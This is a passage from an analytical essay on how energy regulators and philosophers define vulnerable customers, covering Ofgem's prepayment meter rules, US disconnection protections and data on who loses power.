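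European Union law leaves the definition to national governments. Article 28 of the 2019 Electricity Directive requires each member state to define "vulnerable customers" and to protect them. The directive suggests criteria, including income, the share of income spent on energy, the efficiency of the home, age, and dependence on electrical equipment for health reasons, but countries don't have to use any of them. A 2024 amendment requires member states to protect vulnerable customers and households in energy poverty from disconnection. Dawn could therefore be protected in a country that used income and unprotected in one that used age and medical equipment. This flexibility allows for differences in climate, housing and welfare systems, but it also means that countries' totals of vulnerable customers can't be compared and that a company operating in several countries needs a different rule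 for each.

### Four philosophical accounts

Philosophers and legal theorists have argued about vulnerability for decades, mostly in the context of medicine, research and the welfare state. Their disagreements are directly relevant to what a supplier should record.

Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist, argues in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that everyone is always vulnerable. People fall ill, age and have accidents, and they depend on families, employers and public institutions to cope. She criticises the assumption, which she finds throughout American law, that the normal citizen is independent and only special groups need help. She thinks talk of "vulnerable populations" stigmatises the people in them and hides how much everyone else relies on support. People differ in how well institutions have equipped them to cope. On this view, Dawn and her supplier's chief executive are both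 vulnerable to cold, but the executive can rely on savings, a well-insulated house and a lawyer.

If Fineman is right, a supplier should start with protections that apply to every customer, such as never letting a meter cut off the supply on a winter night. But a supplier with one free engineer can't use a property everyone shares to decide which of two homes to visit. Fineman could answer that she is asking how institutions should treat people in general, not how to ration their help, but the supplier still has to ration it.

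The bioethicist Florencia Luna offers a more practical alternative in *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels* (2009). She criticises research guidelines for listing groups such as the poor or pregnant women as vulnerable. Such a label attaches to the whole person and tends to stay. Luna prefers to speak of layers of vulnerability, which people acquire in particular circumstances and can also lose. A woman acquires one layer if she lives in a country that denies her reproductive rights, and another if she is too poor to get round the law, but being a woman does not make her vulnerable by itself. In later work Luna added that some layers set off others, and that these deserve attention first.

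Dawn's bereavement is a layer of this kind. She lost an income and the person who understood the bills, which led to the debt, and the debt led to the meter. Ofgem's 2013 strategy takes a similar approach, warning against simply labelling people "elderly" or "disabled". It notes that a person who has lost a partner isn't necessarily vulnerable in the energy market, but may be if the partner had managed the bills.

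Layers are hard to program because they interact. When the heating goes off, a damp flat and a child's asthma are far worse together than the sum of their separate risks, so the simplest method, giving Dawn a point for each risk factor and adding them up, would understate her risk. Ofgem's 2025 lists, which it says are not exhaustive, contain 21 characteristics and circumstances, which can occur in $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, combinations. That is roughly the number of indebted electricity accounts in Britain, so no supplier could learn from experience what each combination means for a customer.

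In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that vulnerability is a relation, because people are always vulnerable to somebody or something, and with respect to some particular interest. He uses this to explain why we owe more to some people than to others. He thinks the underlying reason is that the more somebody's welfare depends on our choices, the greater our responsibility to protect it. The usual explanation is that we take on special duties by making promises, signing contracts or having children.

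Dawn depends on her supplier in this way. It can turn off her heating with a command, and can generally object if she tries to switch to another company while she is in debt. On Goodin's account, the supplier has a special responsibility to her even though it did not cause her husband's death or her low pay. Goodin allows several parties to share responsibility for the same person, which addresses an objection suppliers might reasonably raise, that they are being made responsible for poverty because they happen to be the last company in line. Dawn is also vulnerable to her landlord, who could repair the damp, and to the government, which sets her benefits, but it is the supplier that decides whether to disconnect her.

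Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds try to combine the universal and the particular in their edited collection *Vulnerability* (2014). They distinguish three sources of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and varies with age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, and may be brief or lasting. Pathogenic vulnerability is a kind of situational vulnerability that arises from abuse, injustice or domination, or from a response meant to help that made things worse.

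Kai's asthma is inherent, and Dawn's bereavement and damp flat are situational. Her prepayment meter is close to what the three philosophers mean by pathogenic. Ofgem once favoured these meters as an alternative to disconnection, but Dawn now loses her heating whenever she runs out of money, so a measure meant to protect customers has given her a new way to be harmed.

The same idea applies to attempts to identify vulnerable people. Ofgem warned in 2017 against telephone scripts that begin every call with a long list of intrusive questions, which might put off the customers they are supposed to find. Marking customers as vulnerable can also take away their choices. In Centrica's inquiry, the customer in the refuge had repeatedly asked for a prepayment meter. A system that blocked these meters for everyone with her history would have denied her one. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds place great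 weight on this loss of choice because they think protection should increase people's control over their own lives wherever it can.

### What a program would have to store

These accounts lead to different designs. If vulnerability is a fixed attribute, a supplier can store a value $v_i$ of 1 or 0 for each customer $i$. This suits a few conditions that rarely change, such as permanent blindness. On Fineman's view, $v_i$ is 1 for everybody, so the supplier can stop storing it and change the standard process instead.

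If vulnerability is a state, the value also depends on time, $v_i(t)$, and each entry needs a date and a reason to review it. Choosing when an entry should expire is difficult. Suppose the supplier records Dawn's bereavement in March and lets the marker lapse after a year. It disappears just as she starts her new job, while she is still repaying the debt she ran up while grieving. Ofgem gives a similar example in its guidance, of someone who was made redundant and remains vulnerable after finding work because of debts from the months without work. Some episodes also begin and end without the supplier hearing from the customer, as Ofgem acknowledged in 2017.

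If vulnerability is a relation, its value also depends on the action $x$ that the supplier is considering, and can be written $v_i(t, x)$. Suppose that Dawn has a 1% chance of losing her heating next month if she stays on credit and a 15% chance on prepayment, and that the supplier treats anything above 5% as unacceptable. In October the system estimates her current risk at 1% and allows the switch, which raises her risk to 15%. A check on her present condition misses the harm that the next action would cause. Before allowing the switch, the system needs to estimate what her risk would be afterward and compare it with her risk under the alternatives.

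This is harder than looking up a flag, because the supplier has to make a prediction, and the prediction depends on the details of the action. Dawn's risk on prepayment would be lower if the supplier collected the debt slowly, gave her enough emergency credit and answered her calls. But the relational reading fits the prepayment scandal better than the others, since many of those customers were coping until a supplier changed how they paid. A sensible system would probably store some fixed facts and some with dates attached, and use both to predict the effect of each possible action.

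### The dispute over Ofgem's definition

Ofgem reopened the question in September 2024 by asking whether others agreed that updating the definition should not be a priority. The consultation received 67 responses. According to Ofgem's summary, *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy Refresh*, most respondents who answered this question agreed because a broad definition can cover many kinds of situation. A sizeable minority wanted changes.

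The most common request, made by charities, consumer groups and at least one supplier, was to add financial vulnerability to the definition. The Committee on Fuel Poverty, which advises the government, called it "simply confusing" to leave it out when so much of the strategy concerned affordability. In its response, *Ofgem’s Consumer Vulnerability Strategy Refresh Consultation* (2024), the committee argued that including financial vulnerability would bring Ofgem's work on the subject into one place.

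Ofgem's definition seems to cover financial vulnerability already. A low income is a personal circumstance, Ofgem lists it as a risk factor, and its examples of detriment include struggling to afford bills, so Dawn's lack of money counts. The disagreement is about what should follow from that. Baringa estimated that three quarters of households in debt are financially vulnerable. If so, a rule that stopped enforcement against all vulnerable customers would exempt most of the people who owe money. That might be the right policy, but Ofgem would be deciding who pays for unpaid energy by amending a definition. Ofgem preferred to deal with financial vulnerability in its work on debt relief and affordability, where it can set separate tests for who receives help.

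StepChange argued that the word "significantly" sets too high a threshold, and it preferred the FCA's wording. It feared that suppliers would treat vulnerability as an extra to consider in unusual cases instead of assuming that any customer might be vulnerable, and it linked this attitude to the prepayment scandal. Other respondents also wanted Ofgem's definition to follow the FCA's more closely, and one asked specifically for the four drivers.

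StepChange is right that the wording invites suppliers to look for exceptions. But neither "significantly more likely" nor the FCA's phrase, "especially susceptible", sets a threshold, so switching to the FCA's phrase would not tell a supplier where to draw the line. StepChange's cases suggest that wording was often not the problem. One client needed a constant supply of electricity to refrigerate his medication. He kept losing power, and he stopped taking the medication because he could not be sure it was safe. His supplier had already registered him as vulnerable, so changing the definition would not have helped him.

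In April 2025 Ofgem kept the definition and described it as "intentionally broad". It argued that vulnerability is complex and often temporary, that a more prescriptive definition would miss some of its forms, and that a broad one still allows narrower definitions for particular schemes. The last argument is the best, because a household may need protection from a prepayment meter without needing large-print bills, and a single definition can't determine who needs each.

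Ofgem's case was weaker on whether definitions matter at all. In its consultation, Ofgem maintained that changing the definition would not affect outcomes for vulnerable customers, but also that the broad definition "ensures" that companies consider every aspect of vulnerability. These claims are hard to reconcile. The second also seems inconsistent with the scandal, which happened while the broad definition was in every supplier's licence.

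Citizens Advice Scotland argued in its *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy Refresh CAS response* (2024) that there was "no time to waste" on long deliberation over the definition, and that Ofgem should concentrate on action. It wanted suppliers to write off debts that people could never repay, arguing that such debts point to a fault in the market, not in the people who owe them. Putting action first is surely right for customers like StepChange's client, whose needs are on file.

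But the charity also asked the industry to agree on what data to collect about vulnerability, in a single format for all suppliers. To do that, suppliers would have to define vulnerability after all, by deciding which facts to record, when each one expires, and whether it describes the customer, the household or the company's own conduct.

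## How has vulnerability been turned into rules for debt decisions?

Ofgem had already settled many of these details for forced moves to prepayment meters (PPMs). After the prepayment scandal, it had to tell suppliers which households they must never force onto a PPM and which they could move only after a closer assessment. It first tried to do this in the *Involuntary PPM Code of Practice*, a voluntary agreement with suppliers from April 2023. That September, it rewrote the code as licence conditions and as *PPM Guidance (Safe and Reasonably Practicable)* (2023), and made both compulsory from November. Suppliers must still apply the older test of whether prepayment is "safe and reasonably practicable" for the customer, but the rules now also specify ages, diagnoses and a sum of money.

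### The procedure

Before imposing prepayment, a supplier has to work through roughly these steps:

1. **Debt.** The customer has owed at least £200 for the fuel in question for three months or more after the bill, and is not on a repayment plan or moving to one.
2. **Contact.** The supplier makes at least ten attempts to reach the customer over three months, through several channels, and visits the home at least once to look for signs of vulnerability.
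3. **"Do not install".** The supplier must stop if nobody in the home can operate and top up the meter. It must also stop if the household includes a child under two, a person of 75 or over without support in the house, someone with a chronic, severe or terminal illness, or someone who needs a continuous supply for health reasons, such as a ventilator, refrigerated medicine or a warm home.
4. **"Further assessment needed".** If the household includes a child of five or under, or someone with another serious illness, a serious mental health condition or a temporary difficulty such as pregnancy or bereavement, the supplier must assess whether it could afford its energy on prepayment.
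5. **Review.** People outside the debt recovery and installation teams assess the case. During visits, a welfare officer or another senior decision maker must be present or on call to decide "edge cases", where the risk is borderline and the assessment is inconclusive.

Leaving out the review, a supplier may impose prepayment only if

$$T \land C \land \lnot D \land \lnot (F \land H)$$

where $T$ means that the debt meets the trigger, $C$ that the supplier has completed the contact attempts and the visit, $D$ that the household belongs on the "do not install" list and $F$ that it belongs on the "further assessment needed" list. $H$ means that prepayment would leave the household without energy often or for long periods, at the risk of significant harm.

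Small differences in wording can change which debts qualify for action. The April code barred action on debts less than three months old "or" below £200. When Ofgem restated the ban as a trigger, the "or" had to become an "and", because otherwise a fortnight-old debt of £200 would have been enough. The licence and the guidance are still inconsistent, because the licence sets the trigger at "more than" the amount in the guidance, while the guidance sets it at "£200 or more". A programmer therefore has to choose which version to apply to a customer who owes exactly £200, though few ever will.

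The £200 threshold probably excludes few households. Average arrears exceed £3,200, and Ofgem did not expect a debt to last three months without passing £200. The contact requirements and the two lists therefore provide most of the protection.

Customers on the first list can still choose prepayment. Their consent must be unmistakable and given without pressure from the supplier, which must record when and how they gave it. These rules would have let the woman in the refuge have the meter she kept asking for. A database can easily store the date and method of consent, but it is much harder to record whether a customer in debt felt pressured.

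Ofgem began to evaluate the rules in 2025 and planned to finish in the first half of 2026. The thresholds do not seem to have changed since September 2023. In late November 2026, Citizens Advice's *Stop your energy supplier moving you to prepayment* still listed the same £200, three-month and age limits.

### Three households

Suppose three households each owe £600 for electricity on a bill that is four months old, and none has a repayment plan.

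The first family has a child aged 18 months. If the supplier knows this, it must not impose prepayment, whatever the parents earn. The debt remains, and the supplier can still send bailiffs or go to court if this is fair and proportionate. In *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023), the decision that introduced the final rules, Ofgem acknowledged that suppliers might use these methods more often. The protection ends in six months, when the child turns two and the family moves to the second list, so the supplier needs the child's date of birth. The Priority Services Register doesn't separate children under two from slightly older ones, because its category for young children covers everyone aged five and under.

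The second household has a child aged four, so the supplier must look at its budget. If the family needs £38 of energy a week in winter and has £35 left after other essential costs, it would regularly run out of credit, and prepayment would not be safe. If it had £40 left, it could pay for its energy but hardly any of its debt, and the supplier would have to consider other approaches, such as delaying the repayments.

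The supplier may also make "reasonable energy saving assumptions". If it assumes the family could use 10% less, the weekly cost falls to £34.20 and £35 is enough to cover it. Ofgem doesn't define "reasonable" here, or give a number for "frequently", so two conscientious assessors could reach opposite answers about the same family.

The third household never answers. After ten attempts to contact the customer and a visit, the supplier must make a reasonable effort to judge the risk without the customer's help, and write to the customer to explain what happens next. Ofgem generally expects the supplier to check its own notes and to try asking bodies such as the council or a housing association. The supplier may then seek a warrant or switch a smart meter remotely. A warrant can increase the debt. Ofgem's *Extending protections on prepayment meters installed under warrant* (2025) describes a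 cap on the warrant costs that suppliers can recover where stricter limits don't apply. The cap is £150, a quarter of what this household owes.

If the supplier has only a postal address, it doesn't have to make all ten contact attempts. Ofgem reasonably wanted to avoid harassing people with letters, but as a result, the households that suppliers know least about get the fewest chances to explain themselves.

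The formula requires $D$ to be true or false, but for the silent household it is unknown, and the supplier may proceed as though it were false. In 2022, British Gas abandoned about 7% of its warrant visits because it found a vulnerability. If 7% of silent households had somebody on the first list, a supplier that moved 1,000 of them to prepayment would include about 70 that Ofgem meant never to have a prepayment meter. The share could well be higher, since illness is one reason for not answering.

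### The precautionary principle

Ofgem's "precautionary principle" does not prevent this. Suppliers must assume that any customer facing involuntary prepayment for debt is probably in financial difficulty, and is therefore more likely to self-disconnect. For households on the second list, this presumption obliges the supplier to assess their budgets. Prepayment is unsafe only if the supplier finds that they would lose supply often or for long periods, with a risk of significant harm. If the supplier can't complete the assessment after trying to make contact and visiting, it can use its own discretion, so it may install the meter even though it has found nothing to rebut the presumption.

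StepChange objected to this discretion when Ofgem consulted on the rules. The charity welcomed the code and wanted it in the licence, but feared that the discretion would weaken it and leave people in difficulty exposed. Others asked Ofgem to explain how suppliers should use their discretion. Ofgem thought no more guidance was necessary, because a supplier that went ahead would do so at its own risk and might have to reverse the decision.

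That risk may be small. If a supplier imposes prepayment on a "do not install" household without following the rules in full, Ofgem expects it to restore a credit meter within 24 hours and pay compensation, according to Credit Connect's trade news report *Ofgem sets out prepayment meter expectations to energy suppliers*. But a supplier that made its ten attempts and its visit may well have followed the rules. It also has to learn about the household's vulnerability before it can put anything right.

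A good argument against giving silent customers complete protection is that anyone who could pay but preferred not to would do best to ignore the letters, and other customers would cover the cost. Ofgem's answer is to let suppliers install a prepayment meter first and require them to watch closely afterwards. The supplier must put £30 of repayable credit on each new meter, try to speak to the customer three times in the first fortnight, and monitor top-ups. At £4 a day, the £30 lasts about a week, so a silent household could lose its supply before the supplier has finished trying to reach it.

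### How Ofgem moved the lines

Ofgem changed several categories between April and September 2023. In the table, "encouraged" means that Ofgem encourages suppliers to make sure prepayment is safe for the household but does not specifically require the further assessment.

| Household | April code | September guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Person of 85 or over, without support | Do not install | Do not install |
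| Person aged 75 to 84, without support | Further assessment | Do not install |
| Person of 75 or over, with support | Further assessment | Encouraged |
| Child under two | Further assessment | Do not install |
| Child aged two to four | Further assessment | Further assessment |
| Child aged five | Encouraged | Further assessment |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | Both lists | Do not install |

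Ofgem presented the new age limits as an expansion of protection, which was true for most of these groups but not for the one in the third row. In April, suppliers had to assess an 80-year-old who lived with a healthy son. In September, Ofgem moved older people without support to the first list and dropped the rest from the second. The 80-year-old's age alone no longer triggers the assessment, though the general safety test still covers him, and so do the lists if he is ill.

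Most suppliers disliked using age, arguing that it should count alongside a customer's other circumstances and that prepayment would suit some families with small children. The consumer groups wanted every child under five on the first list. They disagreed about older people. Two wanted to lower the age limit to 65 and two to 75, while others wanted to ban involuntary prepayment altogether. The campaign group 38 Degrees sent in more than 19,000 responses from the public, 95% of them in favour of protecting all households, but people who answer a petition are not a representative sample.

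For older people, Ofgem relied on research into cold homes and winter deaths. It also noted that they are more likely to have long-term illnesses and less likely to be online. For babies, it cited their need for more calories to grow in a cold home, and the harm that can last into adulthood. The evidence on cold homes also covered older children, so it doesn't by itself justify setting the cutoff at age two. Ofgem described its choice as a balance between that harm and the risk of more unpaid debt.

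Ofgem estimated that the final rules would add between £4 and £16 a year per household in bad debt, compared with £3 to £14 under its earlier proposals, and put the benefits at two to six times the costs. Suppliers thought Ofgem had overstated the benefits and that nobody could predict how customers would react. Ofgem accepted that forecasts were uncertain and used the way people pay their water bills as a guide.

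These figures support the package as a whole better than they support the exact ages. Ofgem judged that moving an age group from one list to the other was mostly a transfer, because the extra costs and benefits tended to cancel out. That gives little reason to choose an age limit of two over five, or 75 over 85. Ofgem's doubts about suppliers probably mattered more. Consumer groups did not trust suppliers to assess families with young children properly, and Ofgem agreed that it did not yet have evidence of robust processes.

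Energy UK, the suppliers' trade body, still thinks the balance is wrong. *Energy Debt Everyone Pays* (2026), its report, blames "a series of regulatory actions" for making it easier to get into debt and harder to get out. It points out that energy debt rose sharply after the period of highest prices, not during it, and that no other utility has seen a similar increase. The timing is consistent with this argument, but also with households falling further behind on bills from the crisis that they could never afford. Ofgem's evaluation was supposed to examine how much the rules had affected debt.

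The April code also placed emphysema and chronic bronchitis on the first list but COPD, the general name for those two diseases, on the second. A supplier could have found the same patient on both lists. Respondents asked Ofgem to move COPD to the first list, and Ofgem did so, calling the split an unintentional oversight.

But the correction was incomplete. The first list still covers "chronic/severe" conditions such as respiratory disease, while the second covers "respiratory conditions" among other serious illnesses. Asthma is a chronic respiratory disease, so the guidance can be read as ruling out prepayment for Kai's household or as only obliging the supplier to check what his mother can afford.

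Some respondents wanted serious mental illness on the first list as well. Ofgem refused, partly because these conditions vary so much in severity. It also feared that suppliers would expect stronger evidence from customers if a diagnosis guaranteed protection.

### Medical certificates, winter bans and medical dependence

Many American states already require such evidence. Their rules mostly concern disconnection, since British-style involuntary prepayment is uncommon there, but their regulators must also decide whom to protect.

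Ohio's regulations allow a health professional to stop a disconnection for 30 days by certifying that losing service would be especially dangerous to someone in the home. The household can renew the certificate twice in 12 months, giving 90 days in all. A customer with permanent lung disease has no medical protection for the other 275 days. Massachusetts matches the length of protection more closely to the illness. Households in financial hardship must renew a certificate every three months for a serious illness, but only every six months if it is chronic.

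A medical certificate is easy for a computer to process because it has a signature and an expiry date, and it spares debt collectors from making a medical judgement. But the patient has to know that the protection exists, see a doctor and submit the form on time, and anyone too ill to do this becomes a false negative.

Winter bans on disconnection replace part of the judgement with fixed dates. Massachusetts bars utilities from cutting off heating between mid-November and mid-March, and Pennsylvania restricts disconnections from December to March. A program can apply the dates perfectly, but utilities in both states also need to know about customers' finances. Massachusetts limits its ban to households in financial hardship, and Pennsylvania's mainly covers those with incomes up to 250% of the federal poverty level. Minnesota requires customers to agree a payment plan and keep to it. A ban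 covering every household would remove these tests.

Massachusetts also protects infants, but only up to 12 months old and only in households in financial hardship. The family with the 18-month-old would not qualify there, though in Britain it is on the first list. Both regulators presumably knew much the same medical facts about babies and cold homes, so the difference suggests that the choice of whom to protect is in large part a political one about cost.

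New Zealand has a narrower category, "medically dependent consumers", for people who rely on mains electricity for critical medical support, so that losing it could kill or seriously harm them. Retailers must not disconnect them for non-payment. The category followed the death in 2007 of Folole Muliaga, who used an oxygen machine at home, after her electricity company cut off the power over a debt of about NZ$168. The protections were voluntary until January 2025, when the Electricity Authority made them compulsory.

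This definition depends on what would happen without electricity, not on a specific diagnosis, so it can include someone with a rare condition that no official thought to list. But it leaves out a healthy baby in a freezing house and most people whose main problem is money.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a requirement like "safe and reasonably practicable" a standard, and one like "no child under two" a rule. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that the main difference is when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance when they write a rule, but a standard leaves much of it until a person has to act or a court has to judge what they did.

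Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to use, so Kaplow concludes that rules are the better investment when the same kind of case comes up often. A rule is worth writing if

$$N\,[(c_S + e_S) - (c_R + e_R)] > K$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions, $c_S$ and $c_R$ are the costs of making one decision under the standard and under the rule, $e_S$ and $e_R$ are the average costs of mistakes, and $K$ is the extra cost of writing the rule.

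Nobody has published the real costs, but an invented example shows why the volume of debt cases favours a list and why the quality of assessments still matters. In this example, the list costs £2 million more to write, but checking a child's age against it costs £5, while a careful assessment costs £60. If mistakes cost the same under both methods, the savings cover the extra £2 million after about 36,000 decisions. British Gas's agents made some 58,000 warrant visits in 2022 alone. If mistakes under the list cost £40 more per decision, it takes about 133,000 decisions.

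Kaplow's argument also helps answer one of the suppliers' objections. Some told Ofgem that it might not need the age limit of 85, because most people of that age would fail the safety test for other reasons. This supports the limit, because if nearly every assessment would reach the same result, the supplier can skip it and save the cost, and few customers lose anything.

Rules also help customers. Citizens Advice can tell a parent that a supplier can't force prepayment on a home with a child under two, and the parent can repeat this to the supplier over the phone. Customers would find it much harder to argue with a company about what is reasonably practicable. In its 2026 discussion paper, *Future of Prepayment*, the charity calls the protections "significantly better" than before 2023, though it still sees problems. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the lists, because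 suppliers also had to make more contact attempts and Ofgem checked their work, including body-camera footage.

When a child turns two, the family loses the protection of the outright ban, even though the child is no safer in the cold than the day before. Kaplow would attribute this to the rule's simplicity, since a rule can be as detailed as its author likes. Ofgem could have combined the child's age with the condition of the home and the family's income, but suppliers would then have needed all three facts about every household, and they often struggle to obtain even one.

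Detailed rules have another limit, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. General words have a core of plain cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, which Hart called the "open texture" of language. Lawmakers can't remove the fringe because they can't foresee every case or decide in advance what they would want in each. He thought officials who insisted on a fixed meaning would be deciding future cases before knowing what those cases involved.

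Ofgem's lists leave many borderline cases unclear. For example, "Children under 2" doesn't settle whether a father's home is covered if his baby stays there three nights a week. The protection for a person of 75 or over applies "without support in the house". In the foreword to the decision, Ofgem's chief executive described it as covering homes occupied only by people over 75. Citizens Advice says it covers people who live alone or with somebody who also can't safely manage the meter. A woman of 78 who lives with her 70-year-old husband, who has dementia, would qualify under the charity's explanation but not the chief executive's, and a supplier's program would need a single answer.

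A standard can also become a rule. Prepayment may not be practicable for a customer who lives "quite a distance" from a shop that sells credit. Ofgem says this depends on the person, and gives the example of someone without a car who has to travel more than two miles. A programmer who needs a number will probably use two miles for everybody, including customers who can walk only a few steps.

Ofgem tried to keep the benefits of both forms. Suppliers must never impose prepayment on a household in a "do not install" category. But Ofgem describes the listed conditions as examples, "not absolute nor exhaustive", and requires suppliers to look for other vulnerable customers and take their situation into account. A program that checks only the lists therefore carries out only part of the duty, and the rest still needs a person who knows something about the household.

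Dawn's case needs such a person. Kai's asthma might rule out prepayment, and Dawn's bereavement would at least oblige the supplier to examine her budget. But she has stopped opening the supplier's letters. If she also doesn't answer the phone or the door, the supplier may never learn about the asthma or the bereavement, and it can treat her like the third household.

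## Who is disconnected, and what harm follows?

If Dawn lived in the United States and didn't pay her bill, her utility would probably cut off her power. Until 2026 nobody knew how often this happened. In 2024 only 30 states required utilities to report disconnections, and only a few of those states revealed where the disconnections happened, according to the Energy Justice Lab's *A lack of data hampers efforts to fix racial disparities* (2024).

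### The first national count

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, published the first national figures in April 2026. Its *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026) puts disconnections for non-payment in 2024 at 13.4 million for electricity and 1.7 million for gas. The country has 143 million residential electricity accounts, so there were about 9.4 electricity disconnections for every 100 accounts.

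The EIA counts each disconnection separately, so a home that loses power three times in a year adds three to the total. The best guide to the share of households affected is an older survey estimate by the researchers Diana Hernández and Jennifer Laird. They found that about 3% of American households lost service in 2015 and another 15% received a disconnection notice, according to the review *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. If 3% of accounts lost power in 2024, each would have lost it about three times on average. The true share may well be higher, since the survey is old and some people won't admit to a disconnection.

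Comparisons with earlier totals can also mislead. *Electric Utility Disconnections* (2026), a document submitted to Vermont's legislature, reports nearly 3 million households disconnected in 2022 but warns that the real number was much higher, because many states did not require utilities to publish their disconnection numbers. Comparing that figure with the EIA's would wrongly suggest that disconnections had more than quadrupled in two years.

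Utilities sent 94.9 million final notices for electricity in 2024, about seven for every disconnection. They also made 11.4 million reconnections. The difference of 2 million between disconnections and reconnections does not measure how many homes stayed without power, since some occupants moved out and others got their power back the following year.

Electricity disconnections peaked in October, at 1.5 million, and were lowest in July, at 967,000. Gas disconnections peaked in April, when there were four times as many as in December. State laws probably explain much of this pattern. *Energy Insecurity and Mental Health Symptoms in US Adults* reports that 24 states ban disconnection between set dates. A program that used disconnections to measure hardship would rate gas customers as worst off in April, just after the coldest months.

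Disconnection rates also vary widely by place. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *First-of-its-kind data shows Americans’ electricity was shut off 13 million times* (2026) attributes high rates in the South to poverty, rising prices, long hot summers and weak legal protection. *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information*, an analysis of the EIA data by the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, reports 58 disconnections for every 100 customers at Public Service Company of Oklahoma. One network company in Texas reported 1.24 million disconnections, 9% of the national total, or 36 for every 100 customers. By contrast, *The incidence of extreme economic stress* (Steve Cicala, 2021) reports that the two largest utilities in Illinois disconnected about 150,000 of their 5 million customers in 2019, or 3 in every 100.

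Repeat disconnections probably inflate the Oklahoma figure, and prepaid plans may account for some of them.

### Race, income and neighbourhood

Cicala, an economist, matched the Illinois utilities' reports for more than 1,300 zip codes with census data. In 2018 and 2019, the odds of disconnection were about four times as high in Black and Hispanic zip codes, after he adjusted for the distribution of incomes and other characteristics. Customers there were also two to three times as likely to be on a deferred payment plan. The fourfold figure compares a zip code where residents are all Black or all Hispanic with one where nobody belongs to that group, and few zip codes are close to either extreme. In his model, a ten-percentage-point difference in a group's share of residents multiplies the odds by $4^{0.1}$, or about 1.15.

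*Racial and Economic Disparities in Electric Reliability and Service Quality* (Pradhan and Chan, 2024) examined much smaller areas in Minnesota, each with about 1,250 people and served by Xcel Energy, the state's largest electricity company. Between 2017 and 2019, Xcel disconnected 33.2 of every 1,000 households a year in the tenth of areas with the highest share of people of colour, and 9.5 in the rest.

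The Energy Justice Lab's article is one of several accounts in which this threefold gap remains after adjusting for income, and it is as large as the gap before adjustment. Pradhan and Chan instead find that each ten-point rise in the share of people of colour goes with 2.93 more disconnections per 1,000 households. The figure falls by about a quarter, to 2.24, after they control for income, poverty, unemployment, renting, the age of the housing and other factors. That is still large compared with the average of 6.8 per 1,000 over the whole period, which included a pandemic ban on disconnections.

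A third study, published in *Nature Communications*, covers four large California utilities. Co-author Sanya Carley describes the results in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *A Data-Driven Look at Utility Disconnections*. Zip codes with more Black and Hispanic households had higher disconnection rates, even after the researchers controlled for income, energy costs and poor housing, though Carley does not say how much higher. Disconnections rose in colder months in the north and centre of the state, and in hotter months in the south. Carley gives the number of customers as 26 million, but this is probably the number of people served, because the state has only about 14 million residential accounts.

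Carley sees strong evidence of "something unique about race and ethnicity" behind the higher rates, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Black and Hispanic families in the United States typically have much smaller savings than white families with the same income, and a family with savings can keep paying its bills for a while after someone loses a job. Savings may therefore explain some of the difference in rates.

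A more basic limit of area data is that they don't show which households lose power. If 15 homes are disconnected in a neighbourhood of 500, half of them Black households, the published rate is 3% whether all 15 are Black households or none are. Surveys of individuals help fill this gap. *Addressing energy insecurity* reports one in which Black respondents had higher odds of receiving a disconnection notice, as did tenants, people with more children and people who relied on an electronic medical device. The racial pattern is therefore not just a product of averaging over neighbourhoods.

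Surveys don't explain how the pattern arises, though. A household's chance of losing power is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{shutoff}) = P(\text{eligible}) \times P(\text{shutoff} \mid \text{eligible})$$

A household becomes eligible for disconnection once it has owed enough money for long enough. If Black customers fall behind more often, a larger share of them will be eligible. If a utility disconnects Black customers more readily than white customers with the same debts, a larger share of eligible Black customers will lose service. These problems need different remedies, but the area studies measure only their combined effect. Cicala acknowledges that he could not see individual customers' use, payments or balances, so his results are consistent with utilities that consider only the bill. Pradhan and Chan make no causal claim either, and do not infer deliberate bias. Xcel later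 agreed to pay for an outside study of the disparities, as Jossi reported in *As utility shutoffs soar in Minnesota, Xcel Energy agrees to consumer protections*. With account records, such a study could measure the two effects separately.

### Between the notice and the shutoff

Most final notices don't lead to a disconnection. Korb and Lee-Babineaux, in *From Notice To Action* (2026), followed four households in the days after a notice arrived. They worked with Uplight, which sells software to utilities, and presented the results at a conference of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE). The participants kept diaries on their phones for five days in late 2024, filming their homes and recording their attempts to pay.

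| Household | Income as share of poverty line | Overdue | Time left at the start | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 356% | $274 | 1 day | Chemotherapy and leave from work; payment delayed in the post |
| B | 98% | $12,873 | 10 days | Inherited a damaged house that already had debts |
| C | 58% | $472 | Under 7 days | An assistance plan expired and revived an old debt |
| D | 35% | $1,014 | Under 7 days | Electricity prices outgrew a fixed income |

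Household A was the closest to losing power, and one of its members had cancer, but a program that judged vulnerability by low income or large debt would rank it as the least vulnerable.

Household B mistook a final notice for junk mail because it came in the same plain white envelope as the utility's advertisements for LED lights. Households C and D treated the shutoff date as a deadline for negotiating and assumed the company would not act once they had spoken to it. C gave up on an application for state help because the website did not work properly on a phone. B had previously failed to get help because a spouse could not produce formal payslips.

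All four avoided automatic payments. Three did so because they might not have enough money in the account on the payment date, and a failed payment could bring overdraft fees. A collections system might score this as a sign of carelessness, although it was closer to caution.

By the end, each household had paid or taken steps towards an arrangement, usually after talking to a person on the phone. Korb and Lee-Babineaux suspect that the diary itself prompted some of this. Four households can't represent millions, and people who complete 18 tasks for a researcher are probably better than most at dealing with letters. The study shows how a household that is trying to pay can look like one that isn't, but it provides little evidence about customers who never respond.

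### Did remote disconnection raise the numbers?

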